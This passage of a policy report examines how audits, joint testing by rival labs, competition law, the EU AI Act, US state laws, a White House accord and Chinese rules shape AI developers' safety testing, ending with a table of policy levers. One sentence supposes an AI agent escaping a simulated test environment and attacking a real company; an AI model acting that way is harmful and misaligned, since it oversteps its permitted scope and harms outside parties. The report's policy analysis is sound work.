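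An audit produces no evidence unless the developer has tested, so it cannot replace the developer's test. But it may make the test more effective by ensuring that the developer acts on every warning. For the developer described earlier, which ignored two fifths of its warnings, this would raise the effective detection rate from 48% to 80%.

Of these designs, having the government evaluate what developers cannot test seems the most attractive where it has the expertise. This needs no subsidy, and no one has to judge whether a submitted test was good enough. But developers and evaluators have to agree on who covers which danger, or each may assume the other has covered it.

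### Joint testing and competition law

Rivals could also test the safety of each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic briefly gave each other access to do this in 2025, hoping to find blind spots in their internal evaluations. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* describes this as a rare collaboration at a time of fierce competition.

Pooling test results could benefit both firms in the earlier example, where the two systems share any flaw. With a 16% risk and tests that catch 75% of unsafe systems, each firm's expected payoff was about 0.11 if both held back and kept their results private. Suppose they instead pool their results and their tests miss flaws independently. If the systems are unsafe, the chance that at least one reaches the market falls from 44% to 6%. Each firm's expected payoff rises to about 0.38.

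Pooling also makes each firm more willing to test in this example. If its rival tests, a firm would pay up to about 0.14 for its own test when they share results, compared with 0.08 when they don't. But if the fee were above 0.14, one firm might rely on the other's test.

A firm that has already found a shared flaw gains nothing by warning its rival, so the two have to agree to share results before they know them. Competition law can make such agreements risky. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and injured parties can sue for three times their losses. Sharing test results could show each firm what the other is about to launch and how capable that system is. An agreement to postpone launches is legally riskier because it closely resembles an agreement to restrict supply.

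Antitrust law already leaves some room for cooperation. The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act lets companies notify the government of a joint research venture. Courts must then weigh the venture's benefits against its harm to competition, and successful plaintiffs can normally recover only their actual losses. EU law allows some agreements that promote technical progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefits. In 2023, Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on which safety coordination the law permits.

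An exemption that covers only test methods and results is easier to justify than one that also covers launch dates. Two firms that agree on launch dates could stop a dangerous race, but they could also use safety as an excuse to keep selling old products at high prices. Choi and colleagues' main model leaves out this danger because competition in the model divides the market without lowering prices. An independent laboratory could reduce the risk by collecting both firms' results and telling them only about shared faults.

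Competition policy can also affect safety by changing the number of firms. Qi finds that more competitors lead to earlier releases and worse systems, so an authority that breaks up a concentrated AI market might increase the danger. This does not justify letting rivals merge, since concentration has other drawbacks that Qi's model omits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related finding by Fudenberg and Koh that firms find it harder to sustain a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities. Shared tests could help by making those capabilities visible.

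### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to test. According to Qi, developers must show that systems the Act classes as high-risk meet its requirements before selling them. Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 calculations have further duties, including reporting serious incidents and running adversarial evaluations, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate these models itself. But according to Choi and colleagues, the Commission has proposed delaying parts of the Act until 2027.

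How far these duties apply before a launch is disputed. Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. But Article 55 requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use. If the exemption takes priority, the Act may not cover a dangerous test of an unreleased model. It is also unclear whether a test counts as real-world testing if an agent escapes a simulated environment and attacks a real company.

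In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. Its replacement, SB 53, became law a year later and requires disclosure but not testing to a set standard, as Qi notes. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

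SB 53 can turn a developer's own promise to test into a legal duty, which also gives cautious developers a reason to promise little. New York's RAISE Act, as the governor signed it in December 2025, takes a similar approach, requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

The US federal government relies on voluntary commitments. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House,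 major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls.

The accord originally had no deadlines. In December, the companies agreed that by the end of the month they would hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan notes that the commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An audit could therefore finish after an irreversible launch, too late to change the decision to launch.

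Qi's model suggests that voluntary commitments can work if outsiders can see when a company breaks one and can punish the company for it. Public deadlines help outsiders see a broken commitment but don't help them punish it. Qi cites Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause development or delay launches when safety measures fell behind. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued.

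Since August 2023, China has required public generative AI services to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment before launch. Qi reports that the authorities had approved thousands of filings by October 2025. Qi treats the requirement as an example of a mandatory delay, but it is also a duty to test. Its effect on safety depends on whether the assessment finds dangerous faults and whether developers can fix them during the review.

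### The levers compared

Each policy changes a different part of the developer's calculation. The table includes liability and prize-sharing for comparison.

| Lever | Quantity it changes | Effect on testing | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Developer's loss from an accident (L) | Increases it within a range, if the test is good enough | Firms cannot pay for the largest accidents |
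| Sharing the winner's prize | First-mover advantage (k) | Weakens the reason to launch before testing | The winner may refuse to share |
| Tax on expected harm | Cost of a launch or trial | Discourages full launches but leaves trials the wrong size | Regulators cannot see developers' beliefs |
| Limited release, then approval | Number of people exposed at first | Caps trials but does not require them | The regulator may misjudge the risk |
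| Duty to test | Removes the choice to launch untested | Requires a test | Developers choose the weakest test allowed |
| Duty to publish | What customers, rivals and regulators know | Can reduce it if ignorance is allowed | Developers avoid bad results by not testing |
| Waiting period | Profit lost by testing before launch | Makes weak tests worth running at moderate risks | The wait is wasted if developers neither test nor improve the system |
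| Minimum safety standard | Earliest date of a legal launch | Requires proof that the system meets the standard | Nobody can measure safety reliably enough |
| Public evaluation | Detection rate of outside evidence (q) | Increases or reduces it, depending on the design | Developers rely on it instead of testing |
| Test subsidy | Test fee (c) | Increases it if the fee is the obstacle | Delay often costs more than the fee |
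| Joint testing | Combined detection rate of rivals' tests | Can make each test more valuable | Competition law, and tests that miss the same faults |
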